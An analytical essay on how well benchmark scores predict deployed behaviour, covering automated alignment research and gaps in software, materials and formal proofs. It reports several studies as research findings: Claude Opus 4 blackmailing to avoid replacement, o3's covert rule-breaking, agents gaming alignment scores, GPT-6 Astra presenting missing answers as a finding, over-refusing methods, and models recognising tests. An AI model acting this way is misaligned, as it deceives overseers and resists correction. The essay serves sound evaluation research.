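| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Choices in text adventure games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train the behaviour out of a small open model of roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it. The rules barred agents from copying behaviour from a stronger model or using benchmark data, and a monitoring model checked their code before each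 run.

Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed:

share closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) ÷ (1 − untrained model's score)

The agents optimised the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If there is no improvement on any one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero. The measure therefore rewards methods that reduce the failure on every benchmark. The share resembles PGR, but its upper end is a perfect score instead of the performance of a model trained on correct labels. The percentages from this experiment are therefore not comparable with the PGRs from the first.

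According to Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Sycophancy was among the hardest failures, at 26%. On the hidden tests, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. These tests are closely related to the benchmarks because Chen and colleagues wanted to measure the same mechanism in new circumstances. They also used the hidden tests to choose one of the leading methods for further trials.

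One of those trials applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the gains on the hidden tests persisted. The other used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. An AI auditor invents a scenario meant to provoke the behaviour and talks to the model for one, three or five turns. An AI judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. At both the original and larger sizes, the trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

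These audits are the strongest evidence in the study, because no one had used Petri to develop or select the methods. They make it unlikely that the agents had only taught the models to answer benchmark questions. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and other Claude models proposed the methods and checked the code. A weakness shared by Claude models could therefore have affected every step.

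The agents' methods also had side effects. Anthropic announced that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but Chen and colleagues say only that the fixes "largely" preserved them. They tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following with 200 to 300 questions each, and these tests could miss a fall of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within its margin of error, but a fall for every method is unlikely to be due to chance.

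The paper's title also became more cautious. An earlier version appeared on Anthropic's research blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the result to "well-characterized" failures.

### What happens with only one benchmark

The result probably depended on having to improve several benchmarks together. When Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark to optimise, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on the two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the team had not optimised. The negative figure means that the model did worse on that benchmark than before training.

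Chen and colleagues repeated this with jailbreaks on a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents each optimised for a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on three benchmarks that team had not optimised for, the average change was close to zero for all three teams. Each time, results improved on one benchmark and got worse on the other two.

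A jailbreak benchmark used alone also rewards a model for refusing everything. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. In the worst cases, the model helped with only 6% of harmless requests. Yet on two of the three benchmarks, the rejected methods scored far higher than the accepted ones. On one, they closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the accepted methods. An agent that saw only the benchmark score would have had good reason to prefer the rejected methods.

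How well a method transferred therefore depended heavily on which measures the researchers chose. That choice is hard to get right in advance, and Chen and colleagues advise using as many benchmarks as possible. Their own suites worked well, but they tested for failures that the field had studied for years, and people had selected and inspected each benchmark by hand.

### Benchmark scores and audit scores

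If benchmark scores are a good proxy for behaviour in Petri audits, methods with higher scores should also do better in those audits. Chen and colleagues tested this for deception and prompt injection by comparing treatments, as studies of trial-level surrogacy do in medicine. They ranked all the methods that had improved the benchmarks and passed the capability check, picked four from different parts of the ranking, and ran 100 audits on each. In the table, lower audit scores indicate safer behaviour.

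| Method's position in the benchmark ranking | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Behaviour in audits improved as benchmark scores rose, but nearly all of the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. For prompt injection, the middle-ranked method gained 6.2 points and the best gained 6.6. For deception, the best method was no better than the middle one, and the worst left the model significantly more deceptive than before training, even though its benchmark score had risen slightly.

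Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Above a certain score, further gains on the benchmarks may not predict behaviour in audits. Small models trained for half an hour may not be able to become much safer. Or the benefit may keep growing, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. The first explanation would be the most worrying for automated research, because agents are best at pushing a score higher than people would have the patience to.

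Another experiment suggests that models with high benchmark scores can still behave very differently. Chen and colleagues reran the search for methods to reduce two failures, power seeking and sycophancy, but allowed only methods that an AI judge considered novel. For power seeking, the best novel method matched the ordinary method on the benchmarks and was far safer in audits. For sycophancy, the novel method had the higher benchmark score but did worse in audits, where it was barely better than the untrained model. The experiment compared only one pair of methods for each failure, so it does not establish how often benchmark and audit results differ.

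### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven failures, and on all seven the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

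The people could not test their ideas, see a score or try again, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. This matters especially because the score is a geometric mean, so an idea that improves most benchmarks still scores zero if it fails to improve one. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Some might have done so after one round of feedback. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

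One chart in Anthropic's announcement makes the agents' lead over human researchers look larger than it was. For deception, the chart shows that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20%. But the agents' figure is the average of their best results over several runs, while the human figure is the average of all the human ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea, which would put that idea between 62% and 71%. The two leading methods both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

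An experienced researcher's choice of starting point seems to have added little to the agents' results. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that began with one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. In a test on jailbreaks, five agents given five different human ideas converged on similar methods after about 20 attempts. All the runs drew on published human research, so the experiment does not establish that agents can do without people's ideas.

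*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of how people and research agents work together, found by contrast that people still played a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. The two findings are compatible because, in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them, and the agents only had to raise the score.

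### The trial on Claude Opus 4.8

Most of these results come from small models that nobody would use for important work. In an early study, Chen and colleagues tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training that included material on alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly lower on a general capability index (156 compared with 158). This setup mimics a possible future in which each model helps align a stronger successor.

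The agent worked on all ten failures together and could change only the training data. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

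This is an impressive result for so little data, but the comparison favours the agent in two ways. The 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts on the same kind of audit the agent was optimising. The production training also had to prepare the model for many situations outside these ten failures, so comparing the number of examples is not a fair test of efficiency. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks, which a developer might well want to do before release.

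It is also unclear why data alone worked so well here. When Chen and colleagues restricted agents to ordinary training on examples in the small-model sycophancy experiment, the best method closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 26% when agents could also change the training method. A stronger model may learn more from good examples, or an average audit score may be easier to improve than a set of benchmarks on which one failure brings the total to zero.

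Two longer runs used open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents spent a week on each, also optimising Petri scores for ten kinds of harm together. The average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger. Improving one kind of behaviour rarely made another significantly worse. The main conflict was between safety and helpfulness. In the 32-billion-parameter run, the highest-scoring solution had more than twice the score of the eventual winner, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 were at least partly for this reason.

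### Gaming of the scores

Some runs in both experiments gamed the score instead of solving the problem, and the researchers excluded them. In August, this affected 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), none of which Chen and colleagues reported as a main result. The monitor was a Claude model, so the 2.4% includes only gaming that such a model can recognise. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the gaming, because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, but warns that later models may not.

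*Aligning Autoresearch* presents a benchmark that tests whether research agents can find this kind of gaming, and current agents could not find it reliably enough. This is a reason to want checks that do not depend on another agent's judgement. It does not show that Anthropic's monitor missed many cases, since the two tasks may differ in difficulty.

### How far each measure is from deployed behaviour

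A measure can be distant from deployed behaviour because the model differs from the one people will use or because the test differs from real use. A score also becomes less informative once agents have optimised for it. The table orders the results by these criteria, with the most distant measures first.

| Measure | Result | Model tested | Did agents optimise it? | Distance from deployed behaviour |
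|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGR on chat | 0.97 | 4 billion parameters | Yes | Very far, since it measures accuracy in judging replies |
| PGR on mathematics and code | 0.94 and 0.47 for the best method | 4 billion parameters | No | Very far, though on new tasks |
| Capability tests | Instruction-following fell in all ten cases | 2 to 7 billion | Only to pass a check | Far, since they cover three skills and no safety |
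| Helpfulness preferences | Gain of 0.5 points, within noise | Claude Sonnet 4 | No | Far, since the model is realistic but the test does not measure safety |
| Safety benchmarks | 26% to 96% of the gap closed | 2 to 7 billion | Yes | Far, since the questions are fixed and the models small |
| Hidden safety tests | Better than untrained for all ten failures | 2 to 7 billion, and larger | No | Far, but with new questions or situations |
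| Petri audits of the main methods | Better in almost every comparison | 2 to 7 billion, and larger | No | Intermediate, since the conversations are open-ended but simulated |
| Petri audits in the week-long runs | Average score fell by 1.3 and 2.2 points | 32 and 72 billion | Yes | Intermediate, with larger models |
| Petri audits of the early Opus 4.8 | 65% of the gap closed, against 72% for the released model | Near-production model | Yes | Nearest, but still simulated |

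None of the results comes from a model in actual use. The closest comes from audits of a near-production model in simulated conversations, but the agent had optimised for those audits. The audits that agents had not optimised for used much smaller models. Only the Sonnet 4 trial tested an agent's method on a production model using a measure the agent had not optimised for, and it found no clear gain. That trial addressed a different problem from the August experiment, so it does not contradict the success on Opus 4.8.

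Petri also cannot show how a model behaves when it believes no one is testing it. In the three runs that optimised Petri scores, Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that made the model more likely to recognise a test. But the judge could detect this only from what the model wrote, and a model could treat a conversation as a test without mentioning it. Petri can also miss rare failures. An audit of 548 conversations, the number in the week-long runs, has only about a 42% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a rate high enough to matter in a widely used system.

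Chen and colleagues describe all their evaluations as proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, and say their results may not extend to the hard-to-check research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Within those limits, the August results are good evidence that agents can reduce known failures in small models, and that the improvement extends beyond the tests the agents optimised for.

### Later experiments

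No outside team seems to have published a replication of either experiment, although Anthropic has released the code for both. Related work is appearing quickly. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that train a base model to improve six capabilities together, scored on tests that the agents never see. This evaluation is stricter than the chat test in the April experiment, but it measures what models can do rather than whether they behave as intended.

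The closest later work on alignment is ARCH, a system its developers describe in the LessWrong post *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. A group of agents works for about 16 hours and submits a couple of hundred findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. The system scores every finding on a held-out measure and posts it to a leaderboard. Even so, the developers found it hard to judge whether a run had produced good research. They tried using the score, surveying researchers and reading transcripts in detail. The most useful method so far has been to copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy what it is working on.

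## Gaps between test scores and results in use: software, materials and mathematics

AI-designed drugs do better than other drugs in Phase I, but nobody knows yet whether they also do better in Phase II. Other fields can show how often a better early score leads to a better result, if someone has measured both. Software has the most evidence of this kind because a programmer can review code on the day an AI agent writes it, whereas a drug trial takes years.

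### Code that passes its tests

Until early 2026, the usual test of AI coding agents was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. The agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the real fix, and writes a patch. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a program then runs one set of tests to check that the problem is fixed and another to check that everything else still works. In real use, the project's maintainers also have to decide whether to merge the patch into the code that everyone uses.

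METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, without telling them who or what had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people, all of which the projects had already merged. They approved only 68% of these, so their decisions are fairly noisy. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with approved patches for 34% of the problems would score 50%.

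Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated ones (standard error 2.7), and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem.

Newer models did better on both measures. The automated score rose 9.6 points a year faster, but the evidence for this difference is weak (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), so the gap could have been widening quickly or closing. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

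OpenAI had already announced in February 2026, for other reasons, that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress among the best models. It said that the models had been trained on some of the problems and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. In a later discussion of coding benchmarks, OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different change that works equally well.

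Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. The two assessments are compatible, because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed. If 5% of the problems have tests that reject correct solutions, those problems make up a tenth of the failures of a model that scores 50%, but half of the failures of a model that scores 90%. As models improved, the remaining differences in score increasingly reflected faults in the tests.

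Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built its FrontierCode benchmark around whether a project's maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects and specified what would make a patch fit to merge, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it has any fault that a maintainer would consider disqualifying.

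Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) presents a version with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Many of the new criteria cover requirements not stated in the instructions, such as fixing a second copy of a bug elsewhere in the code.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
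| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

The two versions rank the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, so the older score predicted the ranking on the newer version well. It was a poor guide to the size of the differences. Gemini 4 Argon was seven points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the older version and 19 points behind on the newer one. The two strongest models lost the least when the standard rose, which suggests that their advantage extends to the unstated requirements. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. FrontierCode is still a proxy because it uses written criteria in place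 of a maintainer's decision about a live project.

### Whether the work gets done faster

In early 2025, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. At the time, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

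METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update (METR, 2026), it estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to join. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted a large time saving.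 But no reanalysis can measure the speed-up on tasks that developers never submitted, just as drug companies cannot learn how candidates they never tested in people would have performed.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot in which all participants had the same task: eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is evidence that better models now help people more, at least on a task where success can be measured by timing a program. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it does not directly update the 19% figure.

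Other estimates depend on what people count. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in spring 2026, respondents estimated that AI had made their work twice as valuable, up from 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's staff, who knew how wrong such impressions had been in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa of METR infers from this only that individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

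*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity more than they raised the firms' software output. With AI agents, reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Code was written faster but piled up at the slower review stage, as drug candidates do when a company has more than it can afford to put through late trials.

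### Complete pieces of work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

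In one failure relevant to automated research, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that these newer models also fell short of the employee standard, although they lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

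A model can score 65% without producing any usable work, because a finished piece has to meet all its important requirements. If a piece has ten requirements and the model meets each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole piece is acceptable is p¹⁰. That is about 1% when p is 65%, 35% when p is 90% and 82% when p is 98%. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation shows why partial scores may improve for a long time before any of the work is good enough to use, and why usable work may then quickly become common.

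The Remote Labor Index has risen in this way. According to The Decoder, it consists of 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is an increase from six to about 99 of the 240 projects in just over a year. Some of the improvement before July came from giving agents better software, more money to spend and a second agent to criticise their work before they submitted it. Customers could do the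 same, so this part of the gain is also real.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge so that its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge was much more lenient than people were. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. A customer could have relied on it to choose between two models, but it would have badly misled them about whether either was good enough.

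The judge failed partly because checking this work takes the same skills as doing it. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge had to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it.

### Crystals predicted by computer

Materials science has a problem closer to that of drug discovery, because computers can score candidates far faster than chemists can make them. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME, a system that proposes new crystals and predicts their energy. A slower calculation based on quantum mechanics then checks the best proposals. A crystal counts as stable if it has no tendency to break down into other compounds, which means that

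E(crystal) ≤ the lowest energy of any mixture of competing compounds with the same overall composition

By this test, GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. About 381,000 were still stable when the team also compared the new structures with one another. By the end of its training, more than 80% of the structures the model selected passed the quantum calculation. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable structures, which is good evidence that the energy predictions are often right.

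The calculation describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero. It doesn't cover how to make the compound or what it could be used for. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were slight variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements that would rule out most uses. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted structures that chemists had made. That answers doubts about whether the crystals can exist, but not about whether they are useful.

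The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, went further by making predicted compounds. Its software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another program identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. Szymanski and colleagues reported in 2023 that the lab had made 41 of 58 intended compounds in 17 days, and described them as novel.

Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the materials was new. The predictions had given each element its own place in the crystal, but in real samples two elements often share the same places at random. They thought that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. The program that analysed the X-rays compared each product with the predicted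 ordered crystal, so it missed the same disorder that the predictions had left out. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but maintained that the work had shown what an autonomous laboratory could do.

A similar dispute followed in 2025. Researchers at Microsoft used a generative model, MatterGen, to design a crystal with a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and a partner laboratory made a sample that measured 169. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the sample was a disordered compound that chemists had described decades earlier, and that MatterGen's training data included it. The measured stiffness was fairly close to the target, so the model had made a useful prediction, but apparently about a known compound.

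These disputes concern particular lists and samples. Nobody has measured what share of predicted crystals become useful materials, because chemists have made so few of them. In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain, which could help supply the missing results.

### Proofs checked by machine

In mathematics, a test can come very close to the goal. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the theorem is true as stated.

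Selecting from many attempts does no harm here, because a faulty proof cannot pass the checker by luck. If an AI system tries a million proofs and one passes, that proof is as good as if it had been the first attempt. Developers can therefore train and search against the checker as much as they like.

AI has made rapid progress under these conditions. In 2026 AI systems proved major new results in several branches of mathematics, some with proofs checked in Lean. Anthropic reports that its newest models also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began a project in 2024 to formalise the theorem, with five years of funding.

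Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. It can be harder for other problems. In late 2025 the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for an open problem posed by Paul Erdős. Mathematicians pointed out that Erdős had stated the problem in more than one form, and that Aristotle had proved an easier form than the one specialists had been working on.

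Programmers can use the same kind of checker to prove that a program meets a written specification. If the specification leaves out something the user needs, the program may be useless even though the proof is valid. The check is equally strict in both cases, but one result is much more useful because its formal statement includes more of what people want.

### Tests that a model recognises

Unlike a crystal, whose energy is the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. For a random pair of one test record and one real record, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, would rate the test record as more test-like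 83% of the time. The figure for humans was 92%, and guessing would give 50%.

Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider first whether the situation was a test. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. This is only a correlation, and a model's written statements may not reveal what drives its behaviour.

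Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found stronger causal evidence. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from its written reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests, though probably not all of it.

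This effect can make a safety score improve while behaviour in use stays the same. Let q be the share of test runs that a model recognises, a its failure rate when it recognises a test and b its failure rate when it does not. Then

measured failure rate = qa + (1 − q)b

With the blackmail figures, a is 6.5% and b is about 55%. If the model recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate is 45%. If a later version recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 11%, even though a and b have not changed. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in use is 55% in both cases. These numbers come from one artificial scenario and an old model, so they illustrate the arithmetic and do not estimate how often current models misbehave.

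### Where better models narrowed the gap

| Field | What the test covers | What people want | Effect of more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patches | Whether the code passes selected tests | Code that maintainers will merge | Both results improved, and the trend in the gap is unclear |
| Freelance projects | Whether the work matches a professional's | Work that a client will accept | Large improvement on a measure close to use |
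| Crystals | Calculated stability | New compounds with a use | More candidates, with little evidence on usefulness |
| Formal proofs | Whether the proof follows from the axioms | A true theorem that matters | Large improvement, with almost no gap to close |
| Safety tests | Behaviour in staged situations | Safe behaviour in use | The gap may widen if models recognise more tests |

For freelance work and software patches, better models also did better by the standards of the people who would use the results. The pattern suspected in drugs, where early scores rise but later results do not improve, is therefore not a general rule. The closest parallel to drugs is crystals, where the calculation covers only an early requirement and the later ones take a long time to test.

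Speed of feedback probably explains part of the difference. A maintainer can explain within days why a patch is unacceptable, and developers can turn thousands of such explanations into training data or a stricter benchmark. Chemists produce far fewer results, and each takes much longer. AI companies have also put far more money and effort into coding than into crystals, which may be another reason for the lack of progress there.

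Measurements of progress mostly cover work that is easy to check. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1, but specifically "on verifiable tasks". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises METR's later estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Lorica says it is unclear how well the estimate applies to more complex work. METR (2026) also thinks it plausible that agents can solve textbook problems in AI training without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use. That would be consistent with the weak-to-strong method working on small models but bringing no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

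More capable models help most when people can check nearly everything they want from the result, or can soon see what the check missed. People can do neither when testing a model for rare or hidden safety failures. A more capable model may also be better at telling when it is being tested, a problem that does not arise when checking code, crystals or proofs.

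## How far the comparison between drug trials and alignment research holds

The comparison with drugs supports an argument with three premises:

1. AI improves most what people can measure cheaply.
2. In alignment, people cannot directly measure the outcome that matters before they rely on a system.
3. Nobody knows how closely the available scores track that outcome.

It follows that rising scores alone are weak evidence that a future system will be safe.

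The argument uses drugs as an illustration and does not depend on them. Ten Phase II results cannot show whether AI has improved efficacy, and the conclusion would still follow from the premises if AI-designed drugs did very well. The argument also gives no reason to think that agents' methods make models less safe, because weak evidence can still support a true conclusion.

### Cheap measurements improve first

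Automated alignment research has so far made the most progress on problems where results can be scored quickly. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each attempt was short and an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so the agents could try hundreds of methods. Research that lacks a quick score has moved more slowly. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports that his colleagues spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise hard tasks that lack clear criteria, and made little progress (Leike, 2026, *Alignment is not solved*).

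Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects this order to continue. He thinks agents will soon be able to find which training methods raise a given benchmark score. Designing the benchmark is often the hardest part of the research, and he expects it to be harder to automate because agents have no quick way to tell whether a new idea is progress.

The premise is partly true by construction, since people can only demonstrate improvement where they have a measure. An AI model could have become much better at judging research without anyone being able to show it. AI models can also improve quickly at work that is hard to measure. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply, although people have to inspect each project by hand. So the premise describes only a tendency, but a tendency is enough for the argument.

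### What developers can observe safely

Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback (Griffin, 2026, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*). Giving a patient an untested drug is very informative, but the patient may die if the drug fails. An experiment in a petri dish is safe but may not reflect what happens in patients.

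Capabilities research has several options between these extremes. A developer who wants an AI model to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then trade with real money, and then run a company. Each step gives more direct feedback but carries more financial and legal risk, and the developer can try again even after a bad result at the last step. Griffin doubts that alignment has such a series of steps. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and correct its training after the catastrophe.

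This is convincing for catastrophic failures of future systems, but people can observe ordinary failures of present models. OpenAI has counted how often its released models misbehave in real conversations. Another AI model does the grading, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that finding some kinds of misbehaviour depends on the model reasoning legibly in writing, but the count still measures behaviour in use.

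### How well tests predict behaviour in use

The same work gives the best available evidence on whether tests before release predict behaviour afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 series releases.

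For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", which come from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, did so 54% of the time.

The 54% is barely better than chance, which strongly supports the premise that the link between scores and outcomes is unknown. But developers choose challenging prompts to see how a model handles difficult cases, and a test can do that well while poorly predicting how often such cases arise. The 92% counts against the premise because it shows that developers can measure the link and that the link can be much stronger for a more realistic test.

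The correlation between predicted and actual rates is also less impressive than it looks. It was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of a misbehaviour and a release. But some kinds of misbehaviour are probably far more common than others in every release, so a forecast that repeated the old rates would also correlate highly with the actual ones. For GPT-5.4, repeating the old rates did about as well overall as the simulation, which was better for only 11 of the 20 kinds. The 60 combinations also come from only three releases. A statistician checking a surrogate endpoint would treat each release as one trial and want at least ten.

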